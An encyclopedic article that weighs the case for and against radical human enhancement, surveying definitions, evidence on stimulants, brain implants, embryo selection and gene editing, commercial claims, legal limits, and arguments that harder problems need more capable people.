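# Radical human enhancement and the limits of human psychology and institutions: the case for and against

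## What radical enhancement means and what the dispute is about

Human enhancement is a deliberate change to a person's body or mind meant to improve an ability or a life, rather than to cure an illness. Giving growth hormone to a healthy child is a current example. Genetic changes before birth that would make the future adult more intelligent or longer-lived are still mostly a future possibility. Enhancement is radical when it takes an ability well beyond the current human range, or raises many people to levels that are now very rare.

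Philosophers came to the subject late. Russell Blackford's *Destiny and Desire* (2021) names Jonathan Glover's 1984 book *What Sort of People Should There Be?* as a forerunner and dates wider interest from the 1990s. Much of the writing since then concerns doping in sport, the duties of doctors, or what parents may choose for their children, but a broader dispute concerns whole societies. Some thinkers hold that people as they are cannot cope with the problems they have created, and that human abilities should be greatly increased. Others hold that changing minds or bodies before anyone properly understands human psychology and government could make societies more likely to fail.

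### Two definitions of enhancement

Most philosophers define enhancement in terms of either capacities or well-being, according to the entry *Biological Enhancement* in PhilPapers, an index of philosophical writing.

The functional definition treats enhancement as improvement beyond a norm. In *Enhancement*, John Danaher, a legal scholar at the University of Galway, bases the norm on how a trait is spread across the population: if the normal IQ is about 100, a technology that took someone to 170 would be an enhancement. Medical ethics usually takes health as the norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) limits the word to biomedical interventions that improve form or functioning "beyond what is necessary to restore or sustain health". On this view, whether a technology is an enhancement depends on how it is used. Surgery to strengthen an ankle is treatment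 for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win races.

The welfarist definition does not refer to a norm. In *When is diminishment a form of enhancement?*, Earp, Sandberg and colleagues (2014) define an enhancement as any change in a person's biology or psychology that raises the chances of leading a good life in a given set of circumstances. The change does not have to increase an ability. A drug that dulled a soldier's memories of combat would weaken a capacity but might still improve the soldier's life. The person does not have to be ill, either. Concert performers, for example, take beta blockers to reduce an ordinary stress reaction.

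The functional and welfarist definitions of enhancement can classify the same vaccine differently. Smallpox vaccine gives the body a resistance it would otherwise lack, so on a strict functional reading it is an enhancement, both for a child in 1900 and for a child today. On the welfarist reading, it was an enhancement in 1900, when it greatly improved a child's prospects. Now that smallpox no longer circulates, the vaccine does almost nothing for a child's chances of a good life, so it hardly counts as an enhancement. The functional definition also conflicts with the nearly universal view that vaccines are ordinary medicine. A defender can reply that vaccines "sustain" health, but then much other strengthening would count as sustaining health too.

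The norm itself is hard to define. In *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement*, Nick Bostrom and Rebecca Roache (2008) imagine someone whose mental capacity would naturally be two standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above average, but has been lowered by one by a brain disease. Curing the disease is therapy, though it moves someone who is already above average even higher. They also imagine someone without any disease who starts two standard deviations below average and takes a drug that raises their capacity by one. This is enhancement, but it still leaves the person one standard deviation below average.

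Danaher points out a problem with the welfarist definition, which is that it may count almost anything that leaves a person slightly better off as enhancement, including antidepressants for a depressed patient. Its proposers hoped that a shared definition would settle the argument over what enhancement means, but Anna Hirsch (2025) observes that theirs does not seem to have done so.

The border with medicine matters less for radical enhancement, since nobody would call the strength of ten people a treatment. The welfarist definition is still a useful warning that a greater ability may not make for a better life. But it covers only the life of the person who changes, and Earp and colleagues accept that a change could be a true enhancement for that person and still be bad overall, for instance because it causes injustice. The social dispute is largely about such effects on other people.

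### How much, and of what

The usual line between moderate and radical enhancement comes from the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who accepts much of the former and rejects the latter. As Blackford reports the distinction, moderate enhancement raises important abilities no further than people can already reach, or only a little further, while radical enhancement takes them far past that point. Agar's benchmarks are the intellect of Albert Einstein, the sprinting of Usain Bolt and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997. Genetic modification that gave an ordinary person the prowess of an elite athlete would be moderate. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* article on Agar's *Truly Human Enhancement* lists a marathon in fifteen minutes and a life of a thousand years among his radical cases. The border is vague, and Blackford thinks people could argue about whether a drug-assisted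 100 metres in 9.2 seconds is radical, but not about whether a runner with the acceleration of a cheetah is.

Agar's test applies to one person at a time, so it can miss a change that is radical for a society. *HIA and X-risk part 2* discusses human intelligence amplification (HIA) and existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The essay treats a gain of 30 or 50 IQ points as "strong" amplification. IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about one person in 740 scores above 145. If everyone gained 30 points, about one in six would. Most of those people would be no cleverer than people who already exist, and most of the individual changes would be moderate on Agar's test. But a country where one adult in six scores that high would be unlike any that has existed. The term "radical"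 therefore also needs to cover raising many people to levels that are now very rare.

Enhancements also differ in what they change. Cognitive enhancement improves thinking, such as memory, reasoning or learning. Bodily enhancement covers strength, stamina, the senses and, by common usage, length of life. Moral enhancement is meant to give people better motives or conduct, and writers call it "biomedical" when it works by drugs, devices or genes. It is the hardest of the three to define, because people disagree about what would count as an improvement. In an example from Mark Rowlands, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a follower of Kant would want people to become better at testing their motives against a universal rule, a follower of Aristotle would want more practical wisdom, and a follower of Hume would want more sympathy. Thomas Douglas avoids this disagreement by focusing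 on particular failings, such as impulsive aggression or a strong aversion to certain racial groups.

The categories matter because changing one trait can leave the others unchanged. According to the encyclopedia, biomedical enhancements work piecemeal and so involve trade-offs, as when a longer life brings more years of frailty.

### Two kinds of limit

People who think present-day humans are not capable enough to deal with their problems have two kinds of limit in mind, and both sides of the dispute appeal to these limits.

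Psychological limits lie in individual minds. Danaher notes that people can keep track of only a few variables at once, while the world has many more. Their biases lead them to err in predictable directions, often towards what they would like to be true. They are also short-sighted. The blogger tsvibt (2025) remarks in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that it is fairly easy to talk oneself out of worrying about something abstract that will happen in twenty years, and much harder with a danger close at hand. Finally, people's sympathies are narrow. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2002), in a talk on his book *Our Posthuman Future*, said that people are altruistic towards kin first, then towards a small circle of friends, and do not feel the same for strangers on the other side of the world.

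One common explanation is evolutionary mismatch, which occurs when a trait that suited the conditions in which it evolved suits present conditions badly. Earp and colleagues give two bodily examples. Strong hunger helped people when food was scarce but leads to obesity when cheap calories are everywhere, and a fight-or-flight reaction that helped against predators now contributes to anxiety and heart disease. Concern limited to a small group of familiar people may be another example, if moral feelings evolved in small groups and people now face problems that involve billions.

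Institutional limits lie in the arrangements between people. An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that organises conduct, such as a court, a market, a school system or a treaty. Its rules tend to change slowly, sometimes because the people in charge of them do, as in the economists' joke, repeated by Fukuyama, that their discipline advances one funeral at a time. Rivalry between states is another limit. The first chapter of *Our Posthuman Future* describes a common worry that if a country bans a biotechnology procedure, the work will move abroad and the country's own industry will suffer. Fukuyama denies that this makes control impossible, but agrees that common international rules would be especially hard to make.

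Such rivalry often stems from a collective action problem, in which each person or state does best by acting in a way that leaves everyone worse off if everyone does it. Suppose ten countries share a fishing ground. Each extra trawler earns its own country 3 million a year but thins the stock, which costs each of the ten 1 million. A country is therefore 2 million better off if it sends one, whatever the other nine do. If all ten send one, each earns 3 million and loses 10 million, so every country ends up 7 million worse off than if none had.

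No one in this example has made a mistake, and a more intelligent fisheries minister would only make the same calculation faster. An enforceable quota would solve the problem, and so might ministers who cared about the other nine countries. This is roughly why Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, the best-known advocates of moral enhancement, doubt that greater intelligence alone can deal with global problems of this kind.

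### The two arguments

The argument for radical enhancement runs as follows.

1. The most serious problems people face outrun the abilities people now have.
2. It is possible to raise those abilities by a large amount.
3. Raising them would help more than it would harm.

*Conclusion:* people should try to raise human abilities greatly.

In tsvibt's version of premise 1, a lack of ideas holds solutions up, because nobody knows how to cure cancer or make a society reliably sensible, and finding out takes brainpower. Their main concern is the danger from artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most of what human minds do, where a first failure might allow no second attempt. Premise 2 is a question for biology and medicine, and Danaher finds the effects of existing methods modest. For premise 3, tsvibt argues that anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but healing the patient requires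 knowing where to cut and what to do next. If good outcomes in hard matters generally need more understanding than bad ones, extra intelligence should favour the good ones.

The argument against starts from the society into which the enhanced people would arrive.

1. Institutions fit people as they are now.
2. Nobody knows how those institutions would respond to very different people.
3. A fast or large change in people could break them.

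*Conclusion:* societies should not enhance people radically, or should not do so until they understand a great deal more.

Fukuyama illustrates premise 1 with the career ladder. In firms, universities and boards of trustees, status and income rise with age, which works because the people at the top eventually retire and die. If people lived to 150 or 200, they would compete for jobs with their own great-great-grandchildren. Fukuyama allowed that a society could adjust, perhaps by having people retrain and start again at forty or fifty, but it would be a very different society. He makes a parallel claim about political equality, which he thinks rests on the observed fact that people do not differ very much from one another. *Our Posthuman Future* states the general thesis that human nature "shapes and constrains the possible kinds of political regimes".

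Premises 2 and 3 both appear in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, where tsvibt, who works on intelligence amplification and favours it, collects reasons it might be a bad idea. One is that nobody understands the far tails of cognitive performance, so any strong tendency shared by very intelligent people would come as a surprise and have large effects. Another is that society has adapted to present conditions. Any ability it has to restrain dangerous technologies is part of that adaptation, and would stop working if conditions changed fast enough. This weakness is called fragility, the tendency of a social system to fail rather than adapt when conditions change quickly or by a large amount.

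Critics can argue that radical enhancement should be rejected, or only that it should be delayed. Fukuyama takes the stronger position and wants biotechnology steered towards therapy and away from redesigning people. Someone who argues only for delay could still hope for radical enhancement eventually. Agar has a different objection. He mainly fears that radically changed people would lose much of what they now value, which could happen even if society's institutions continued to work well.

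The two lists contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest, because the argument for enhancement concerns a need and the argument against it concerns the order and speed of change. One can consistently believe that humanity's problems exceed its abilities and that a sudden leap in ability would wreck the courts, schools and treaties on which any solution depends. The lists do conflict when one claims that enhancement would help more than it harms and the other that it could break institutions. Much then depends on pace, because a gain spread over several generations might have the opposite effect from the same gain within one. On a related point, Blackford, who is open to a radically enhanced future, sees some reason to approach it in small steps, because people deciding now cannot know what values their changed successors will use to judge the result.

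Going slowly does not remove the disagreement, however, because delay does harm if the problems are urgent. tsvibt also suspects that repairing a society that puts its cleverest people to bad uses is itself one of the problems that need more brainpower. If so, waiting for better institutions could mean waiting for something that people today can't build.

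## How far human abilities can be raised with present methods

The cases for and against radical enhancement both assume that people can greatly raise human abilities. As of late 2026, no available method comes close to the 30 or 50 IQ points that tsvibt calls strong amplification. Embryo selection offers the largest gain backed by a serious calculation, perhaps 5 to 7 points, and children selected this way will grow up in the 2040s.

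### Stimulant drugs

Healthy people who want a drug to help them think often take prescription stimulants, mainly methylphenidate (best known as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine and modafinil. Doctors prescribe the first two for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and modafinil for sleep disorders. The drugs work within hours and wear off within a day or so.

Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 adults aged 18 to 35 a single dose of each drug and of a placebo, in four sessions at least a week apart. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which pill was which. In each session the participants worked on eight versions of the knapsack problem, in which the solver must pick the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays under a limit. As in planning a delivery round, the number of combinations soon grows too large to check, so a good solver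 needs a system.

The drugs increased people's effort but did not improve their results. Participants solved about half the knapsack problems, and the drugs did not significantly change that share, though they slightly lowered the value of the items packed. On methylphenidate, people spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones after a placebo. On dextroamphetamine, they moved about seven more items into or out of the knapsack per attempt. Modafinil's effects on time and moves were small enough to be due to chance. But all three drugs reduced the value gained per move, by about as much as making a problem 1.5 points harder on a difficulty scale from 0 to 4.

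People who had packed more efficiently than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while the less efficient tended to rise above it. Regression to the mean would weaken the correlation between a person's two scores, but it would not make it negative. Bowman and colleagues attribute the reversal to more haphazard first attempts on the drugs, which did the most harm to people who normally start with a good plan. This result counts against the hope that these drugs will get more ideas out of the ablest people, though the study tested only single doses on one kind of puzzle.

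In a 2017 chess trial by Andreas Franke and colleagues, 39 players on methylphenidate or modafinil thought longer about their moves and lost more games on time, with no overall gain. When the researchers excluded the games lost on time, the players did better on the drugs than on the placebo. The drugs may therefore help with tasks that reward careful thought and have no tight time limit.

The evidence is a little stronger for memory. *The impact of neuroscience on society*, a 2015 review, found that amphetamine and methylphenidate help healthy people learn, mainly when recall or recognition is tested some time after studying. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* cites a pooled analysis of methylphenidate trials that found some effect on memory but no significant effect on attention or on executive function, the ability to plan and control one's responses. The drugs may help someone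 cramming for an exam, but these effects do not amount to a general rise in intelligence.

### Brain implants

A brain implant reads electrical activity from the brain, sends current into it, or does both. The established devices restore abilities that patients have lost. Deep brain stimulation, which sends steady pulses through electrodes far inside the brain, reduces the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. The cochlear implant, a similar device that stimulates the auditory nerve, lets many deaf people follow speech. Newer devices detect a paralysed person's attempts to move or speak and let them steer a cursor or talk through a computer.

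Francis Willett and colleagues placed electrodes in the brain of a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles (*A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, 2023). A computer turned her attempts at speech into text at 62 words a minute, with about one word in four wrong when it used a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Nicholas Card and colleagues (2024) brought the error rate for another patient below 3 per cent, at a slower pace. The devices helped these patients greatly, but ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, so a healthy person would still communicate better by talking.

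Memory implants come closer to enhancement. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) worked with epilepsy patients whose surgeons had already placed electrodes in the hippocampus, a brain region that forms new memories, to find the source of their seizures. The team recorded the patterns of activity that preceded correct answers in a memory task, then stimulated the hippocampus with similar patterns. Performance improved by about 35 per cent. But this kind of epilepsy often damages memory, so the improvement may have been a partial repair.

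None of these results shows anyone exceeding what healthy people can do. That may still be possible, since researchers have hardly tried. Opening the skull risks bleeding and infection, which a paralysed patient may reasonably accept but a healthy volunteer has little reason to.

### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection here means using genetic scores that predict a trait to choose among embryos made by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Doctors give a woman hormones so that many eggs ripen at once, then collect the eggs and fertilise them in a laboratory. After about five days they take a few cells from each embryo and send them for DNA testing. Clinics have long used such tests to find embryos with an extra chromosome or a single-gene disease such as Huntington's.

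The newer step is the polygenic score, which adds up the effects of thousands of variants, places where people's DNA commonly differs. Researchers estimate each effect by comparing the DNA and traits of a very large number of people. For height, one variant adds between 0.1 and 1 millimetre per copy, and a person can carry two copies (Porneso, 2026, *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*). The parents see their embryos ranked by score and choose one for the clinic to transfer to the womb. Nobody alters any DNA, so the child is one the couple could have had anyway.

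A short formula gives the average gain over an embryo picked at random:

*gain = E(n) × √(r²/2)*

The formula's result is in standard deviations. E(n) is the average value of the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. r² is the share of the trait's variance across the whole population that the score explains. The formula divides r² by two because a couple can choose only among their own embryos, which are siblings, and about half of a population's genetic variation lies within families.

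Selecting the embryo with the highest polygenic score from a batch of ten would raise expected IQ by about 6.5 points over the batch average, if the score explains 16 per cent of the variance in IQ. Sibling embryos have about half the population's variance in the score, so the standard deviation of the score among them is √(0.16/2), or 0.283 standard deviations of IQ. The highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a gain of 1.54 × 0.283, or 0.44 standard deviations of IQ, at 15 points each.

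Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain. Five would give 4.9 IQ points, ten 6.5 and twenty 7.9. The formula still gives 2.4 points with two embryos, though Porneso thinks ranking fails with fewer than five because the embryos are too alike. Better genetic scores would help more, up to a limit. Even a score that explained all the variation in IQ, which no genetic score could, would yield only about 16 points with ten embryos. One round of selection on this scale therefore cannot reach tsvibt's 30 points, however good the genetics becomes.

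Actual couples would gain less than the formula predicts, since it assumes that the top embryo becomes a baby. Many transfers fail, and the couple then moves on to the next-best embryo. If each transfer had an even chance of success, the average gain in the example would drop from 6.5 points to a little under 5. Couples with fertility problems also tend to have few embryos to choose from, which is why Porneso thinks the method suits them badly.

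The gain is also smaller because scores predict less well between siblings than between strangers. In the general population, part of a score's predictive power does not come from direct effects of the child's own genes. Parents who carry variants linked to high test scores may also read to their children more or live near better schools, so the child gets both the variants and the home. Embryos from the same couple would grow up in the same home, so that part of the prediction does not help in choosing among them. Estimates of the loss for cognitive scores range from slight to about half. If the correlation between score and IQ falls from 0.40 among strangers to 0.35 among siblings, the effective r² falls from 16 to 12 per cent, and the gain from choosing among ten embryos falls from 6.5 to 5.7 points.

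Researchers find similar limits with disease scores. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a study of breast cancer scores, found that the embryo with the best score and the one clinics would pick for embryo quality typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, modelled different ways of choosing and found that rejecting only the embryos with the worst scores lowers disease risk much less than transferring the one with the best.

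A score also depends on whose data was used and when those people lived. Most studies used people of European ancestry, and Porneso notes that the predictions are noisier for everyone else. Effects can also change over time within one ancestry group. Variants that were associated with longer schooling for people born in the 1940s may matter less or differently for a child born in 2027.

Nobody has yet checked the formula's predictions against adults who were selected as embryos. Genomic Prediction, the first company to sell polygenic screening of embryos, started in 2019, so the oldest children are still in primary school (D'Agostino 2026, *Optimized Offspring*). The closest substitute is to study large ordinary families. Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) looked at 28 families with about ten grown-up children each and found that the child with the highest genetic score for height was the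 tallest in only a quarter of them, and height is much easier to predict than intelligence.

### What companies sold and claimed in 2026

Polygenic screening is an ordinary commercial service in the United States. D'Agostino reports that Orchid charges $2,500 per embryo, on top of about $15,000 for each IVF cycle. Another firm, Nucleus Genomics, sells screening and IVF together for about $40,000, or the analysis alone for about $6,000. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) describes the firm's advertisements in the New York subway in autumn 2025, which urged parents to have a "smarter baby". A scientist at a third firm, Herasight, said that customers could raise a child's IQ by up to 9 points. By the formula, a 9-point gain would require about twenty embryos and a score that explains 20 per cent of the variance in IQ.

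A larger number circulated in early November 2026. Infovaticana's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026), for example, reported in its headline that Nucleus says its AI picks the child with 14 more IQ points. The number comes from a technical paper that Nucleus published in September. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* explains that 14.3 points is the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. By the company's method, the best embryo would beat an average one by about 7.2 points. This smaller figure is the one that matters to parents, because couples without a test would not deliberately transfer the lowest-scoring embryo.

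The formula reproduces both figures. Nucleus tested its model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in UK Biobank, a large British research database, and reported that it explained about 19 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability. With an r² of 0.19 and ten embryos, the best embryo is 7.1 points above the average and 14.2 above the worst. The dispute is over how far to trust the 19 per cent figure. Porneso says that scores of this kind explain about 10 per cent of a trait on average, which would make the gain over the average 5.2 points. Komando (2026), in a column on the 14-point claim, mentions an outside analysis with a similar result of about 5 points.

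Parents can learn little about any one child from an average gain. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.45, then even with a score as good as Nucleus reports, the higher-scoring of two embryos would have the higher IQ about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, which polices advertising for the American industry, found that the company's evidence did not show that it could accurately identify the embryo with the highest adult IQ, and recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims. Nucleus said it would appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026).

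Doctors' organisations object to polygenic screening as a whole. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that it is unproven and that clinics should not offer it yet. Porneso describes a split among geneticists, some of whom now work for the companies. Those who defend the scores argue that a prediction can be useful even if nobody knows how the variants act, which is true of many predictions in medicine. But a score must still sort people well to be useful, and Porneso points out that people with top scores for a trait often turn out average.

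Embryo selection would have a tiny effect on society as a whole at present. About 2 in 100 American babies are born through IVF. If selection raised the IQ of every one of them by the full 6.5 points, the average IQ of that year's births would rise by 0.13 of a point, and the number of children with IQs above 145 would rise by 5 or 6 per cent. Unequal access could matter sooner than the change in the average, but selection in its present form will not produce large numbers of geniuses or overwhelm any institution.

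### Editing embryos

Editing changes an embryo's DNA, so in principle it can add variants that neither parent carries. Editing embryos became a practical question in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos edited with CRISPR. This tool cuts DNA at a chosen place, and the cell then repairs the cut, often badly. In 2020 a team led by Dieter Egli of Columbia University used CRISPR on embryos to remove a mutation that causes blindness. The repair worked in about half of the embryos, but others lost long stretches of DNA or a whole chromosome.

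In June 2026 Egli's team reported that base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands, made the intended edits without the earlier damage. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) states that the team edited embryos at the one-cell stage and did not let any develop into a pregnancy. The team targeted PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and the HBG genes, which control a form of haemoglobin that babies make before birth. In many embryos, though, only some cells carried the change. Biologists call such an embryo a mosaic, and a test on a few of its cells can miss what the rest contain.

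Chinese laboratories reported base editing in human embryos in 2017, before the Columbia study that Reason magazine called the first use of base editing in embryonic cells. The Columbia work adds precision. Egli says the technique is not ready for clinics. Alexis Komor, who helped to develop base editing, told reporters that the study opens the way to editing for enhancement, and worried that US researchers had broken an informal agreement to hold back.

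Companies are now involved in this research. Nucleus's chief clinical officer is a co-author of the Columbia study, and Preventive, a startup backed by OpenAI head Sam Altman, is researching embryo editing. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that hopes to show that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. These projects concern disease, often caused by a single faulty gene, and raising intelligence is much harder.

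Editing embryos to raise height or intelligence is difficult because it would take so many edits. By Porneso's figures, the most powerful common variants for height add 2 millimetres with both copies, so 10 extra centimetres would take at least fifty edits. Intelligence is at least as scattered across the genome. If each edit had a 90 per cent chance of success, all fifty would succeed in about one embryo in two hundred. An editor would also have to know which DNA letter to change, and for most variants nobody knows this. Polygenic scores don't require that knowledge, because they can use markers that merely sit close to the DNA that matters and are usually inherited with it.

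In *Heritable polygenic editing*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Peter Visscher, Christopher Gyngell and colleagues considered what would happen if those obstacles fell away. They calculated that a fairly small number of edits could greatly reduce the risk of heart disease, Alzheimer's disease, depression, diabetes and schizophrenia. (Savulescu, the advocate of moral enhancement, is one of the four authors.) Such calculations assume that everyone has some liability to a disease, that this liability follows a bell curve, and that people beyond a threshold fall ill. When a disease affects 5 per cent of people, the threshold is 1.64 standard deviations above the average. If edits lowered an embryo's liability by one standard deviation, its risk would drop from 5 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

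Visscher and colleagues describe many-gene editing as speculative but cite predictions that it will become feasible within three decades. Their calculations cover diseases and risk factors such as blood pressure, not intelligence. Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell replied in the same journal that the predictions were too optimistic. They cited uncertainty about which variants cause disease, variants that lower one risk while raising another, and the dangers of the editing itself. The objection about side effects gets stronger as the number of edits grows, because each common variant has been exposed to natural selection in many people, but hundreds of them all pushed in the same direction have rarely if ever occurred together in one person.

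### Legal limits and the call for a moratorium

Most countries with rules on edited embryos forbid using them to start a pregnancy. Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 75 such countries in 2020, five of them with exceptions, and found none that expressly allowed it. British clinics may not transfer embryos with altered nuclear DNA. China made implanting edited embryos a crime after jailing He Jiankui. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, a treaty on medicine and human rights, bars its parties from changing the genome of future generations.

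The United States restricts embryo editing through its yearly federal spending laws. Since 2015, a clause in these laws has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Clinics need the agency's permission for such a trial, so the clause works as a ban, but Congress has to keep renewing it. Another clause denies federal funds to research that destroys embryos. Privately funded laboratories can still do this research, which helps explain why companies matter so much in this field.

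In May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing, meaning changes that children would pass on to their own children. These bodies represent researchers and firms that use gene and cell therapy to treat existing patients, and a disaster with an edited baby could damage the reputation of that work too. The call has no legal force. The Columbia experiments fall outside its main target because they produced no pregnancy, and sixteen months after the call Origin Genomics was openly working towards clinical use.

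The rules on embryo selection are looser. No American federal law limits the traits that parents may select for, and the opinions of medical societies do not bind clinics. Britain allows embryo testing only for serious conditions on an official list, which leaves out IQ. But the *Guardian* reported in December 2025 that British couples had found an apparent loophole, getting their embryos' raw genetic data from the clinic and sending it to an American company for scoring. A national ban on scoring is hard to enforce because scoring requires only a data file, which can be sent abroad.

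The table compares the methods as they stood in December 2026. The gains are for healthy people. The years count from a decision to use the method now, but the last row adds the time the technique itself may need.

| Method | Likely gain in ability | Years until adults are affected | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulant drugs | Small gains in memory; more effort, but no better solutions to hard problems in Bowman and colleagues' trial | None; the drugs work within hours | Wears off within a day or so |
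| Brain implants | None shown above the normal range; large benefits for some patients | None for patients; no date for healthy users | Surgeons can switch off or remove most devices, with some risk |
| Embryo selection | About 5 to 7 IQ points with ten embryos; less with fewer embryos or failed transfers | About 19 | None for the child; the variants are ones the parents already carried |
| Editing one or two genes | Lower risk of particular diseases; no known gain in intelligence | At least 19, and longer while the law forbids it | None; descendants can inherit the change |
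| Editing many genes | Possibly large, but only in models, and those cover disease | Perhaps 50, if the technique takes three decades | None; descendants can inherit the changes |

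## The argument that hard problems need more capable people

Nobody can yet raise human ability by more than a few IQ points, so the argument for radical enhancement is mainly an argument for developing it. Its advocates say that people have too few good ideas for problems as hard as the ones they face, and that more capable people would supply more. The argument also depends on the extra ideas doing more good than harm, and on the more capable people arriving in time to help.

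### The ingenuity gap

The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon (1995), in *The Ingenuity Gap*, asked whether poor countries could adapt as farmland, water, forests and fish became scarce. By ingenuity he meant ideas that people apply to practical problems, whether technical, such as breeding a crop for dry soil, or social, such as arranging emergency credit for regions where the harvest fails. The ideas do not have to be new, and he counted them without grading their quality. A country has an ingenuity gap if it regularly produces less ingenuity than it needs to keep its people as satisfied as they were before the shortage.

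Scarcity increases the need for ingenuity because it makes problems more complicated and more urgent. When a country loses its forests, it loses wood, and rain also washes soil off the bare hills. The silt fills reservoirs and smothers coral reefs, which damages fishing. Officials then have several linked problems to solve and less time for each. If they run farms and water systems more efficiently to make up for the losses, they also remove the spare capacity that used to absorb shocks.

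Limited human intellect is only a small part of Homer-Dixon's explanation for why ingenuity runs short. He describes four obstacles: constraints on science, markets that misprice resources, a lack of money and trained people, and what he calls social friction. Limited intellect is one of several constraints on science, alongside the rising cost of research. Social friction arises because small groups with narrow interests organise faster than the general public, an idea he took from the economist Mancur Olson, and scarcity gives them more to fight over. They then block the reforms that would relieve the scarcity. Making everyone more intelligent would not obviously reduce this friction, because the members of these groups would become more intelligent as well.

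The shortage of trained people also has ordinary remedies. In 1980 sub-Saharan Africa had about 45 research scientists and engineers per million people, while developed countries had 2,900. Schools, salaries and laboratories could close much of that gap without enhancing anybody. Homer-Dixon had no way to measure ingenuity, and he admitted that every generation thinks the world is becoming unmanageable and then often copes well. His work gives some support to the claim that ideas are scarce, but less to the claim that people are not clever enough.

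He does borrow one point from the economist Paul Romer that helps the case for enhancement. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, whereas a skill belongs to one person and dies with that person. A theorem or a new crop variety may be very hard to discover, but it is easy to copy. A few exceptionally able people could therefore benefit everyone else, even if no one else changed.

### Whether small gains add up

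In *Three Ways to Advance Science*, a short piece for *Nature*'s podcast, Bostrom (2008) estimated the benefit. He imagined a cheap, safe drug that improved all-round cognitive performance by 1 per cent. No individual would notice much difference, but if all 10 million of the world's scientists took it, science would speed up by roughly as much as if 100,000 new scientists had joined. Bostrom wrote that not even an Einstein or a Darwin could contribute that much. A later version, published by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours as *3 Ways to Advance Science* (2012), changes "roughly" to "at least" and adds that the true effect is probably much greater.

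The calculation assumes that a scientist's output rises in proportion to ability, but much of a project's time goes on things other than thinking, such as waiting for grants, for cells to grow or for patients to reach the end of a trial. Suppose that thinking takes up 30 per cent of the time. If the drug made people think 1 per cent faster, they would complete about 0.3 per cent more projects, which is like adding 30,000 scientists. Even if thinking took no time at all, the other 70 per cent would remain, so output could rise by at most 43 per cent.

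Bostrom's figure could also be too low. Some problems may be beyond all but a handful of people, and a small rise in average ability would greatly increase their number. If everyone gained a single IQ point, the number of people with IQs above 145 would rise by about 24 per cent, because the bell curve falls so steeply there. A field that depended on such people would gain far more than 1 per cent, and might gain nothing from another 100,000 average scientists. A branch of mathematics would probably gain more than Bostrom estimated, and a field that depends on long clinical trials would gain less.

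Even if Bostrom is right about the benefits, they do not have to come from biology. *Smart Policy*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, counts the web and e-mail among the most powerful cognitive enhancements so far, and warns against fixing on biological methods when others may be more feasible. In *New cause area* (2026), a debate on an online forum for effective altruists, one commenter wrote that a charity working against lead poisoning can raise IQ for less than a dollar a point. tsvibt, who had started the debate, agreed that this would be an excellent use of money if true, but replied that a society can remove its lead only once, and that it is especially short of extremely clever people. Another commenter thought the greater shortage might be of people who can carry out existing ideas, in which case average ability would matter more than genius. tsvibt answered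 that both are probably lacking.

### Why greater ability might favour good outcomes

tsvibt is the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. According to Mother Jones (2026), he spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to keep advanced AI from destroying humanity, and concluded that neither he nor anyone else was clever enough to work it out. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to make the case for editing human embryos.

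His 2025 essay is about whether amplifying human intelligence would raise or lower the existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI). He briefly uses the reversal test, asking why the present level of intelligence should happen to be the safest one. In most of his other arguments, he tries to show that extra ability would help the right side more.

The main one is the claim behind his surgery example, that fewer actions lead to good outcomes than to bad ones, so good outcomes take more understanding to achieve. tsvibt writes that it is likewise much easier to make a pile of nuclear material that melts down than to build one that heats up safely and extract usable energy from it.

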